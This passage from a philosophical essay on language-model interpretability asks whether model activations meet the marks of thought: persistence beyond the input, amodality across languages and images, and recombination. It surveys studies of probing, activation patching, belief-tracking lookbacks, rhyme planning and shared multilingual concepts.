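Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, show how features affect one another when a model processes a single prompt. Arrows run from the features of the input through those in later layers to the predicted word. In Ana's story, the graph might show whether a feature for "in the box" contributes to the answer "box" or whether the model copies the word from earlier in the story. The researchers compute the arrows in a simplified replacement for the model, so they still have to change features in the original to check whether the graph is right.

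### Conditions for representation and belief

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions that these methods would have to establish to show that an activation is a representation. The activation must carry information about a property, the model must use that information in its task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property.

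Correlation alone gives no basis for the third condition. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a brain area that responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If a state represents whatever it carries information about, then this area represents "face or outlet" and is never wrong. To say that it misrepresents an outlet as a face, we have to assume that it has some purpose, such as helping to recognise people. Edits can help to establish such a purpose in a model. Suppose a story says the ball is in the box, but we change an activation to encode that it is in the cupboard, and the model then has Ana open the cupboard. We can reasonably say that the model has misrepresented the story, because it used the altered activation as its record of where the ball is.

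Baker and colleagues also distinguish between information that is useful for a task, information in a usable format, and information that the system actually uses. A rat's brain might carry details about the texture of a maze's walls in a very usable format, even if those details make no difference to finding food. Baker and colleagues don't think everyone should reserve the word "representation" for what a system uses, since different projects need different concepts. But it is hard to tell thought from perception without considering actual use, because showing that a model could use a representation in inference doesn't show that it does.

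Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that a model's representation of what is true should meet to count as a belief. It should be reasonably accurate. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way for different subjects. And the model should use it. The table shows how these standards relate to the marks of thought.

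| Condition | What it would mean for Ana's ball | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe can read the location | None of the marks by itself |
| Usable format | A simple, selective probe can read it | Part of explicitness |
| Use | Changing only the location changes where Ana looks | Explicitness |
| Possible misrepresentation | The model can get the location wrong and act on the error | That the activation has a content at all |
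| Coherence | "In the box" and "not in the box" get opposite verdicts | Availability for combination |
| Uniformity | The same direction marks truth in stories, arithmetic and geography | Availability for combination, and weakly amodality |

Coherence is the most interesting of these for the dispute about infants because it requires the representation to handle negation, which perception may be unable to represent. But a probe could give opposite outputs for "in the box" and "not in the box" just by detecting the word "not". A better test would express the same meaning in many different sentences and check whether the model draws the right conclusions from them.

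Uniformity is weaker evidence of amodality than it seems. Sentences about arithmetic and geography differ in subject, but both reach the model as text.

Harding's conditions don't require a representation to outlast its input, and neither do Herrmann and Levinstein's. An activation at the end of Ana's story could meet all of these conditions even if the model had just recomputed the ball's location from the words "in the box", which it can still attend to.

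## Whether a model's representation outlasts its input

Persistence is hard to test in a language model because, unlike the box behind the screen, the words of Ana's story remain available to it. Most current language models are transformers, whose attention can draw on every earlier position whenever they process a new token.

Attention reads the activations at the words' positions, not the words themselves. In the lowest layers, these activations contain little more than the word, but in higher layers they also contain information from earlier text. In most current models, attention runs only backwards, so the activations at "box" can't change when someone moves the box two sentences later. Software usually stores these activations instead of recomputing them for each new token, but the output is the same either way. We can therefore describe the computation as rereading the text or as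 consulting stored records of it.

The model could answer a question about the ball correctly in three ways. It might reread the source, attending to the sentence about the ball only when the question is asked. It might carry the location forward, copying it to later positions as it processes the rest of the story, and then answer from the copy. Or it might update the location. If the story describes an event that implies the ball has moved, the model could work out the new location and record it before the question is asked.

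*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems in a related way, treating each event as an operation on the state of a system. In the easiest class, retrieval, entries never change once written, so a model could do perfectly just by rereading the input to find the right entry. In the next class, an event can overwrite an entry with a new value, as "the box is now in the kitchen" does. In the most general class, entries can affect one another in any way.

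### What keeps a representation going

The philosopher Jacob Beck proposed in 2018 that perception differs from cognition in being stimulus-dependent. *Border Disputes* (Clarke and Beck, 2023) calls a mental state stimulus-dependent if it is "causally sustained by present proximal stimulation", meaning the light, sound and so on now reaching the senses. If you close your eyes in Times Square, you stop seeing it but can still believe it is in front of you. Light caused that belief, but the belief isn't stimulus-dependent, because it can last without the light.

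Something partly hidden can still count as perceived. If your mother is standing half behind a wall, you represent her hidden half too, and Clarke and Beck count this as perception because light from her visible half sustains the representation. The same applies to Kellman and Spelke's partly hidden objects, but not to the box behind the screen, unless seeing the screen is somehow enough to sustain the infant's representation of the box.

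The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that this criterion counts very brief visual memories as cognition, including one that lasts up to half a second. Beck could allow a short delay before a state stops counting as perception, but it is hard to choose a length that isn't arbitrary, especially if object-files can last eight seconds. He could also say that the criterion only separates perception from everything else, and that cognition requires something more. Either way, lasting a little longer than the stimulus isn't enough to make a representation a thought.

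An example in Beck's *Between Perception and Thought* suggests what else to look for. A hummingbird often flies more than half a kilometre to find nectar, and it needs to return to an emptied flower late enough for the nectar to have refilled but early enough that a competitor may not have drunk it. To time its return, the bird has to represent how fast the flower refills and multiply that by the time since the flower was last emptied. In experiments with artificial flowers, hummingbirds timed their visits in this way. The result of the calculation isn't an amount the bird has seen, so a fading image of the empty flower wouldn't help. Beck argues that the bird can do all this without a propositional format, and he places such abilities between perception and propositional thought.

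To apply the criterion to a language model, we have to decide what counts as the stimulus. *On the Boundary Between Perception and Cognition* raises a similar problem for brains, as well as the question of what kind of dependence the criterion requires. If every stored activation counts as part of the stimulus, nothing in a transformer can be independent of it, but if only the original words count, almost everything is, because the model can keep using the stored activations without the words. It is more useful to treat all the activations at a sentence's own positions as the stimulus, then ask whether a representation at later positions can persist without them.

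### A ball, a box and a kitchen

Suppose a model processes this story: "Ana puts the ball in the box and the shoe in the bag. Ben carries the box to the kitchen and the bag to the garden." It then has to continue the sentence "To get the ball, Ana goes to the". The right answer is "kitchen", although the story only implies that the ball is there. The story includes the shoe and the bag because, if the kitchen were the only place mentioned, the model could answer correctly without tracking the ball.

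The researcher lets the model process both sentences normally. She then blocks attention from every position after the second sentence to the first sentence, in all layers. The activations at the second sentence don't change, so they still contain any information already copied from the first.

If the model relies on rereading, it can still find that the box went to the kitchen and the bag to the garden, but not which one held the ball. Over many stories, with the order of the objects and places varied, it should be right about half the time. If it carried forward which container held the ball, it can combine this with the second sentence to answer correctly. It will also answer correctly if it had already updated the ball's location.

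A second intervention could distinguish between the last two possibilities. The researcher finds where the model has recorded the ball's container after the second sentence, and changes only that record from "box" to "bag". If the model works out the ball's location only when the location is needed, Ana should go to the garden. If it has already recorded that the ball is in the kitchen, she should still go to the kitchen.

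| Hypothesis | After blocking the first sentence | After also changing the recorded container to "bag" |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | "Kitchen" or "garden", about equally often | No later record to change |
| Carrying forward | "Kitchen" | "Garden" |
| Updating | "Kitchen" | "Kitchen" |

Blocking attention might also harm the model for unrelated reasons, since it never had gaps like this in training. The researcher should therefore compare the result with the result of blocking an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

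### Updating the contents of a beaker

Earlier research found signs that models update their representations, but in models whose input always stayed available. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied BART and T5, which use an encoder to process a whole text and a decoder to write a continuation. The encoder's attention runs in both directions, so the activation at an early word can reflect events described later.

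Each text listed the contents of several beakers, then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers trained linear probes to predict each beaker's final contents from the model's representations of the words that described its initial contents. The probes were right for about 75% of beakers with both T5 and BART. Assuming that nothing had changed would have been right for 62.7%, and a probe on an untrained network was right for 64.9%. The probes were right for every beaker in only 14.3% of texts with T5 and 7.6% with BART.

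An intervention provided better evidence. The researchers wrote two versions of a text, one in which the first beaker was drained and one in which the second was. In the activations for the first version, they replaced those at the description of the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the second version. The result should represent both beakers as empty, although this was true in neither text. They then checked whether the model's next instructions made sense if both beakers were empty, which rules out pouring from either one. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions made sense, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original versions. The figures for BART were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

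So these models represented and used facts that were implied by their input but not stated in it, such as that a beaker would be empty after a certain amount was drained. But the encoder had the initial description and all the instructions in its input at once, so the experiment shows that the models updated their representations, but doesn't test whether those representations outlast the input.

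### Following shuffled objects

People often track events by keeping the current situation in mind and updating it as each event happens. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that transformers can solve a tracking problem in a quite different way. In the task, which resembles a shell game, someone repeatedly rearranges three or five objects. After each step the model has to give their order, which no single earlier sentence contains.

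Updating the order one step at a time is difficult for a transformer. To compute the order after step 50, a position needs the order after step 49, which an earlier position must already have computed in a lower layer. Each update therefore takes one layer, so 100 steps would need about 100 layers.

A transformer can use fewer layers by combining the rearrangements before applying them to the objects. Suppose the third step swaps the left and middle objects, and the fourth swaps the middle and right ones. Together they move the left object to the right end and shift the other two one place to the left. This is true for any objects in any starting order. One layer can combine steps 3 and 4 while also combining steps 1 and 2, and the next layer can combine the two results. In *n* layers, the model can combine up to 2ⁿ steps, so seven layers are enough for 100.

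To find out which method models learn, the researchers generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and trained several models on them, mostly a small language model called Pythia-160M. They then ran pairs of sequences that differed only in the first step, and copied activations from one run to the other over longer and longer opening stretches. The stretch that no longer affected the answer grew exponentially with depth, whereas step-by-step updating would have made it grow by one position per layer. Probes for the current order improved with depth in a matching way. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used a similar method to find the rest of the answer. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step updating in any of the models.

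In these models, an intermediate activation can represent the combined effect of several events without representing where any object is. The model gets the right order at each position without carrying the previous order forward. Tracking a situation correctly therefore doesn't show that a model has maintained one representation of it through a series of changes. Li and colleagues say that their tests can rule methods out but can't fully establish which one a model uses. They also leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

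### Looking back for what a character believes

For ordinary language, there is detailed evidence of something closer to rereading. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered about 95% of the simplest questions correctly. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly.

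According to their account, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the position of "beer", it stores the labels for Bob and the bottle alongside the label "first drink". When someone asks what Bob believes the bottle contains, the labels for Bob and the bottle reach the final position, where attention uses them to find the matching record and retrieve the label "first drink". In later layers, attention uses that label to fetch the word "beer". The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback.

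They tested this by copying the activation at the final position from another story into the original. In the original story, the correct answer was the second drink, coffee. The other story had different drinks, and its correct answer was the first, tea. If the copied activation already contained the answer, the model should say "tea". If it contained only "first drink", the model should fetch the first drink in the original story, beer, which was the wrong answer for both stories. When they copied the activation from any layer between 34 and 52, the model said "beer". After layer 56, it said "tea" in all 80 cases.

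Until late in the computation, the final position held no information about which drink it was. The model left that information where it first appeared and fetched it when needed. Because attention reaches only earlier positions, the model must have stored the labels for Bob and the bottle at "beer" before it got to the question, so it did more than search for a word. In the terms used for Ana's ball, this is still rereading, since the answer came from the original sentence.

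Some stories added that Bob could observe Carla's actions, so he should also know what was in her cup. Information about what Bob could see affected the answer through another lookback, roughly between layers 24 and 31, as the model processed the question. That suggests the model worked out what Bob knew when asked, instead of revising a record of his beliefs beforehand. But the question came straight after the sentences about who could see whom, so there was little opportunity to detect an earlier update.

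Prakash and colleagues also ran a blocking experiment similar to the one with the kitchen. They stopped the second sentence about who could see whom from attending to earlier sentences, then restored its access one layer at a time. Blocking any of the earlier sentences made their interventions less successful, so the model was using information from those sentences. But they blocked access while the model was processing the second sentence. To test persistence, they would need to block access only after the model had processed it.

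### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes a representation of a word that the model can't reread because it isn't in the text yet. The researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed one of these features or added a different one, the model could write a line that led up to a different ending.

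This representation is about something the model has yet to write, and it affects several words before the rhyme, so it resembles a trace of the input less than a record of Ana's ball would. But the model can still attend to the first line, including the activations at its end, where the plan first appears. One way to test persistence would be to block attention to the first line halfway through the second. The words already written might reveal the ending, so the test would need half-finished lines that could end equally well in either of two rhymes. If the model still chose the planned rhyme, it must have carried the plan forward.

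### Objects that disappear from a video

Video models are a closer match for the infants, because objects in a video do go out of view. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, call a representation tethered if it depends on the current sensory input, and untethered if it can persist without that input. Their example is a golden ball that moves behind a blue box. The standard image-recognition networks of the time processed each frame separately, so they couldn't use an earlier frame to represent a ball that was now fully hidden. Recurrent networks can retain information between frames, but Peters and Kriegeskorte said that getting them to do this well with natural video was still difficult.

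*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) tested newer networks with a version of the violation-of-expectation method. One of these networks, V-JEPA, learns to predict the missing parts of videos as learned features instead of pixels. Its prediction errors were larger for impossible events, including ones that violated object permanence, than for possible events.

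Prediction error is a reasonable counterpart to looking time, and it has a similar weakness as evidence of thought. V-JEPA predicts what comes next from a window of recent frames. If that window includes frames from before the object disappeared, the network can use them, much as a language model can use the sentence about the ball. To test persistence, researchers would have to keep the object hidden until every frame that showed it had left the window. A network without any other memory would then fail, even if it did well on shorter occlusions.

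### Models with a state that persists

A purely recurrent model, like Munakata's network, can't return to earlier input, so anything it uses later must have survived in its internal state. This makes persistence easier to test but less significant, because the state persists by design and might contain only a compressed record of recent words. Researchers would still need to test whether the model has already updated the ball's location or works it out from that record when asked.

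When an ordinary language model writes out its reasoning, it can keep track of the ball by writing "the ball is now in the kitchen", which becomes part of the text it can reread. Some models instead use latent reasoning, feeding an activation back in as the next input without turning it into a word. The activation could then carry the ball's location from one step to the next. But if the model can also attend to the original story, researchers would need to block that access before attributing a correct answer to the activation.

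### The result that would show thought-like persistence

For Ana's ball, a convincing test would combine blocking with an edit. The model processes both sentences about the ball, then a few about an unrelated topic, such as the weather. The researcher then blocks attention to both sentences about the ball. If the model's output still has Ana going to the kitchen about as often as when the researcher blocks an irrelevant passage of the same length, the later positions must contain enough information to locate the ball.

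She then looks for a record of the ball's location at those positions. If she changes it from "kitchen" to "garden", the model should have Ana go to the garden, but if she changes only the recorded container, Ana should still go to the kitchen. These results would show that the model worked out a location the text never stated, kept it after losing access to the source, and used it. A trace of the words "ball" and "box" couldn't produce this pattern.

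A transformer could fail this test and still answer every ordinary question about the ball correctly. It can normally look up the original sentences, so training may do little to encourage copying their contents forward. Failure would therefore show that the model's representation of the ball depends on access to the input, but not that the model couldn't learn to maintain one without that access.

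## Whether one representation serves every kind of input

Suppose the model reads Ana's story in French, where the English words "ball" and "box" never appear. A good model still predicts that Ana will open "la boîte". It may represent the ball's location the same way it does for the English story, or it may have learned to handle such stories separately in each language. Only in the first case would its representation be amodal.

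For people, the obvious test is whether sight and touch produce the same representation. A text-only model takes in only tokens, so the nearest equivalents are different languages, different scripts, or the same fact stated in a sentence and in code. Models that also take images or sound are a closer match. They usually cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector, which goes through the same layers as the vectors for words.

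### Three meanings of "shared"

Researchers who report a shared representation may have found any of three things. The weakest is similar geometry, meaning that the distances between contents are similar in each format. Two maps of a town have similar geometry even if one is upside down, but moving up the page goes north on one and south on the other. A stronger finding is a shared direction, where the same change in activations turns "in the box" into "in the cupboard" in two different languages. The strongest is a shared direction that also has the same effect on what the model does, whatever the input.

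| Finding | Evidence for it with Ana's ball | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Similar geometry | The same stories are neighbours in English and in French | The two languages use unrelated directions |
| Shared direction | A probe trained on English stories works on French ones | The model doesn't use that direction for French |
| Shared direction with the same effect | A change taken from an English story moves the ball in the French one | The shared code is a code for English words |

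### A concept vector plus a language vector

A small example shows why these come apart. Suppose each activation is the sum of a vector for the concept and a vector for the language. The first two numbers below carry the concept and the third carries the language. ("Placard" is French for cupboard.)

| Word | Activation | After subtracting the language's mean |
|---|---|---|
| box | (1, 0, 2) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
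| cupboard | (0, 1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| boîte | (1, 0, −2) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| placard | (0, 1, −2) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Researchers often compare activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Here "box" and its translation "boîte" have exactly the same concept vector, but their activations have a similarity of −0.6, while those of "box" and "cupboard" have 0.8. Someone relying on raw similarity would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't connect "box" with "boîte".

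Subtracting each language's mean removes the language vector, and the translations become identical. This works only if the two means are taken over texts with the same content. If the English texts were all about boxes and the French ones all about cupboards, the subtraction would remove the concepts too.

Raw similarity can also be high for words with different meanings. If the third number were 3 in both languages, "box" and "placard" would have a similarity of 0.9. So a high score for translations means little until we compare it with the score for sentences that don't match.

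Now suppose French used (0, 1, −2) for "boîte" and (−1, 0, −2) for "placard". The two words would be as far apart as in English, and we could rotate any number of other words in the same way without changing the distances between them. But the direction from "cupboard" to "box" would be (1, −1, 0) in English and (1, 1, 0) in French. These directions are at right angles, so an English probe would be useless for French, and subtracting the means wouldn't help.

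Measures of similarity can't show whether the model uses the shared concept to produce French, but changing an activation can. Adding (−1, 1, 0), the English change from "box" to "cupboard", to the table's activation for "boîte" gives the activation for "placard". If the model then writes that Ana opens "le placard", its French output depends on the shared concept. If it still writes "la boîte", the output must depend on something else, such as a second copy of the concept that only French uses. If it switches to the English word "cupboard", the change must have included the language as well as the concept.

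### A neuron for Spider-Man and a detour through English

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for single units that respond to one idea in several forms. They studied CLIP, a vision system that learned to match images with captions. OpenAI, which built CLIP, describes a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Neuroscientists had earlier found a human neuron that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

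These inputs to the Spider-Man neuron differed in format, but all of them were images. Still, there was some evidence that CLIP used the same representation for different formats. Another neuron responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers could get CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating that neuron. They didn't find a neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there.

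In language models, early evidence suggested that the shared code might be English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English. They gave it four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as "fleur" (flower). To see what the model was computing in its middle layers, they used the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activation into a word using the step normally applied to the final layer's activation.

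In the largest version, with 80 layers, the lens produced nothing recognisable up to about layer 40. It favoured the English word "flower" from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word only in the last ten layers. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model thinks in English and translates at the end, because most of each middle-layer activation pointed in directions that have little to do with choosing the next word, and the logit lens can't detect these. Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

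### Changing the concept without changing the language

The logit lens only observes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, copied activations between runs instead. In one run, the smallest Llama-2 had to translate "book" from German to Italian. In another, it had to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They took the activation at the last position of the first run and put it into the second, one layer at a time. With 200 such pairs, the results depended on the layer:

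| Layer of the copied activation | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied activation changed the language but not the concept. The model seems to determine the output language before the concept, though Dumas and colleagues mention that other researchers found the opposite order when models recalled facts. To change the concept alone, the Dumas team copied the activations at the German word for "book" to the position of the French word for "lemon". The model then produced the Chinese word for "book".

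This could still happen without a shared concept. The model might recognise the copied activations as a German word and have a separate way of translating German into Chinese. So Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over five pairs of languages before copying them. If each activation is a concept vector plus a language vector, the average is

concept + (average of the language vectors)

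and the concept survives intact. If each language has its own tangled code for "book", the average should be a muddle. In fact, the probability of the right Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain. The researchers found the same improvement in several other models, including Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained to be multilingual.

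The five input languages included Chinese, so the Chinese word for "book" may itself have contributed to the improvement. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. They averaged a concept's representation over translation prompts that contained no English, then put the average into an English prompt that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those it wrote when given the English word. This is good evidence for a shared direction with the same effect, at least for simple nouns. They acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently, and that concept and language may still be entangled in subtler ways.

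### From languages to sums, pictures and sounds

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model maps every kind of input it takes into one space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. The name comes from a theory that one region of the human brain integrates information from the different senses.

The comparisons account for the problems with raw similarity by using mismatched pairs as a baseline. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, representations of translations were more similar than those of sentences that didn't match, especially in the middle layers. The representation of "5+3" was more similar to that of "two plus six" than to those of sums with a different answer, so matching digits to number words can't explain all of the similarity. Models trained on images or sounds as well as text also had more similar representations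 for a picture and its caption, or a sound and its label, than for mismatched pairs.

Wu and colleagues then changed activations using English words. In 846 additions such as "4=1+3", they added the difference between the words "two" and "three" to the activations just before the model wrote the last number. At the most effective strength, more than 90% of the outputs had the smaller number followed by a correction, as in "4=1+2+1". This is one of their most convincing results because the model adjusted the rest of the sum to fit the inserted number. In Python, a change based on the words "start" and "end" got a model to add a starting value to a command in up to 67% of 159 cases.

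For images, researchers showed the model Chameleon a picture with two colours. They replaced the activations at the positions of one colour with a vector computed from the English names of that colour and a third one, then asked which two colours were in the picture. At the best layers, the model named the new colour and the unaltered colour in over 80% of 48 cases. If the vector had only made the model more likely to say the new colour's name, it should have interfered with both answers.

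So later layers can use an English word's vector in place of part of an image. That doesn't quite show that they use the image's own representation in the same way, because the model might process the vector as a word even inside an image. The reverse swap would help, such as taking the vector change from red to blue in pictures, applying it to a written story about a red ball, and checking whether the model then treats the ball as blue.

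### The opposite of small in three languages

In the study that examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Using attribution graphs, they identified 27 features that seemed to carry the meaning regardless of language. Twenty of them were active in all three versions.

The researchers then changed each part of the question separately. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing "small" with "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

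These results are close to what the concept-plus-language model predicts, and they extend beyond single words, since the relation "opposite" also transfers. But the first swap didn't work in any of the languages until the features were set to about four times their normal strength, and the researchers used six times. Only 10 of the 27 features were among the most influential for all three prompts. The network may therefore also use language-specific routes, which the swap had to overpower.

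To see how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues compared whole paragraphs with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If each version of Ana's story activated 100 features and 60 of those were active in both, the score would be 60/140, or 0.43. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between Chinese and the two European languages.

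Longer texts scored higher, but this might only be because more irrelevant features had fired at some point. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, checked this by comparing only the first sentences of translated paragraphs, then only the last. The last sentences overlapped more, although they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. This preliminary result suggests that the model builds up a fuller shared representation as it processes more text, and that a test on one short sentence may underestimate how much the languages share.

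### When separate models agree

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks trained on different data, even with no input in common, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a ball and the word "ball" both depend on the same world, so a good enough model of images or of text should come to represent that world similarly.

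"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares two models by finding each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both and calculating the fraction that are the same. If *k* is 10 and the two models share three of a picture's neighbours, that picture scores 0.3. The two models' alignment is the average score over all items. The paper tested vision models on pictures from Wikipedia and language models on the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text were more closely aligned with the vision models. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were also more closely aligned with one another.

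Two separate models can have similar geometry without sharing a representation. Each has its own activation space, so a direction in one has no counterpart in the other until someone supplies a mapping. Researchers have connected vision models to language models with a single learned linear map, which shows that their geometries are compatible, but a shared direction would not need a map.

Recent tests have weakened even the claim about geometry. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that the original comparison of vision and language used only 1,024 pairs. In a set that small, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a red ball might be other toys, and two models could agree on those without agreeing on finer distinctions. With more pairs, the nearest neighbours would be other red balls. Koepke and colleagues found that *k*, the number of neighbours compared,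 has to grow in proportion to the dataset to prevent a sharp drop in agreement. They also found that, among more recent language models, agreement with vision models no longer rises with capability.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much agreement would occur by chance. Shuffling which caption goes with which picture and measuring the agreement again gives an estimate. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater overall similarity in larger models largely disappeared once Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance. Agreement about which items are neighbours still increased with model size, but agreement about how far apart they are did not.

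The alignment score also depends on the images used to measure it, so a single score may not reflect the models alone. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much vision models agree about each image and shows that selecting images by this agreement changes how well vision and language models align.

Philosophers question what the agreement would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but sees no good reason to say they are converging on an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that spurious correlations could produce the agreement, and that we need to look at how models use their representations in a task, which comparing neighbours can't show.

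### Whether the shared code is just English

If a model turned everything it read into English words, it would pass all the swap tests described so far. The French and English stories would produce the same activation, and changing that activation would affect how the model processes both. One might object that this isn't amodality, since the model would be using one format's code to represent all the others.

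Some evidence suggests that a model's shared space favours English. Wu and colleagues found that when Llama-3 processes Chinese text, the logit lens favours the English version of the next word over the Chinese one from about layer 17 to layer 31. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "large" had more direct connections to English output than to output in other languages. But the favoured language depends on training. In Baichuan-2, a mostly Chinese model, Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM, which had a more balanced mix of languages, did not clearly favour any language, yet it also represented translations as similar. So a model can have a shared space without basing it on one language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports that changing the proportion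 of English in training changes how models represent several languages.

What a code can represent matters more than where it came from. French distinguishes a "fleuve", a river that reaches the sea, from a "rivière", which flows into another river. If the middle layers contained only a code for the English word "river", they would lose this distinction. A researcher could check whether the middle layers represent the two words differently, and whether swapping one representation for the other changes the model's answer about where the water ends up. Dumas and colleagues say they didn't study concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

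The same test would be harder for a model to pass with images. A photograph of Ana's ball shows exactly where in the box it lies, which a caption usually leaves out. If the shared code keeps only what a caption would mention, the model could answer "Where is the ball?" the same way for a picture and a story. But it would need a separate visual representation to say how close the ball is to the lid. The experiments with colours can't test whether the model needs one, because a one-word name is enough for the task.

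### Amodality in people

If perception in people is often amodal, as Carey argues, even a perfect result would be weak evidence of thought. In *Modal and amodal cognition*, Kaup, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) distinguish two questions that the word "amodal" makes easy to confuse: whether a representation belongs to a particular sense or is general across senses, and whether its format is iconic or symbolic. They use "modal" for representations that are typically both sense-specific and iconic, and "amodal" for those typically both general and symbolic.

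Whether a representation serves several kinds of input is a separate question from whether its format is more like a picture or a sentence. Kaup and colleagues give the example of the visuospatial sketchpad, a part of working memory that keeps track of spatial layout. It seems to combine information from sight and touch, yet its format is more like a picture than a sentence. Conversely, one theory of vision holds that we recognise objects as arrangements of simple solids such as cylinders and bricks. Such a representation would have separate parts that combine, as a sentence does, but it would still be visual. If we find that the same activation serves words and pictures, we can conclude that it is general, but not whether its format is more like a map or a sentence.

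Thought may not require amodal representations either. Some psychologists hold that our concepts are modal, so that thinking about a dog partly re-creates seeing or hearing one. Most accounts that Kaup and colleagues discuss are hybrids, in which a concept has both a symbolic part and traces of experience. On such an account, a model could think about Ana's ball using one representation for pictures and another for text, as long as it could use both to answer the same question.

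Kaup and colleagues also point out that a representation can involve several senses without being general. The smell of a dog might remind you of its bark because you have learned to associate the two, even if you have no third representation that stands for both. A model could likewise link an English code for "box" to a French one. Changing the English code early enough would change the French answer through this link, and the swap would wrongly appear to show a shared code. To rule this out, the researcher could change the English code after the layers where the link operates, or hold the French code fixed and see whether the answer still changes.

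For a language model, amodality is most useful for ruling out the possibility that an activation only tracks particular words. If a change taken from the English story alters where the model places the ball in the French one, the activation can't just be a trace of the English words "ball" and "box". It might still be a trace of the two concepts, without recording that the ball is in the box rather than beside it. Most of the successful swaps so far involve single words, colours or numbers, for which that distinction doesn't arise.

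## Whether a model can recombine what it represents

Someone who has the concepts of Ann, Bob and owing must still combine them in a particular way to represent a debt. "Ann owes Bob" and "Bob owes Ann" use the same concepts, but Ann is the debtor only in the first. A representation is available for combination only if it can fill different roles and join with many other representations.

The philosopher Gareth Evans stated this demand in 1982 as the generality constraint. It requires, roughly, that if you can think that *a* is F, you can also think that *a* is G, for every property G you have a concept of, and that *b* is F, for every *b* you can think about. For example, if you can think that Ann is rich and that Bob is tall, you must also be able to think that Ann is tall and that Bob is rich. An infant who could represent height only for things behind screens would not meet the constraint.

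In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related claim about how minds actually work, called systematicity, which says that the ability to have some thoughts comes with the ability to have others of related structure. Nobody, for example, can think that Ann owes Bob but not that Bob owes Ann. The claim extends to inference, as Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. Anyone who can infer "A" from "A and B" can do so whatever A and B are about. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts have parts, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged as well as to what they mean. They doubted that neural networks could explain this, because the units in a network are only causally connected. They accepted that a network could implement a system of structured symbols, as a microchip does, but then the symbols would explain thought and the network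 would only be the hardware that runs them.

A language model can write both sentences about the debt, but that shows only that it can combine words. To test its activations, a researcher could take the representation of Ann from a context where she is the debtor, put it in the creditor's role, and check whether the model then concludes that Ann is owed money.

### Two ways to put a debt into vectors

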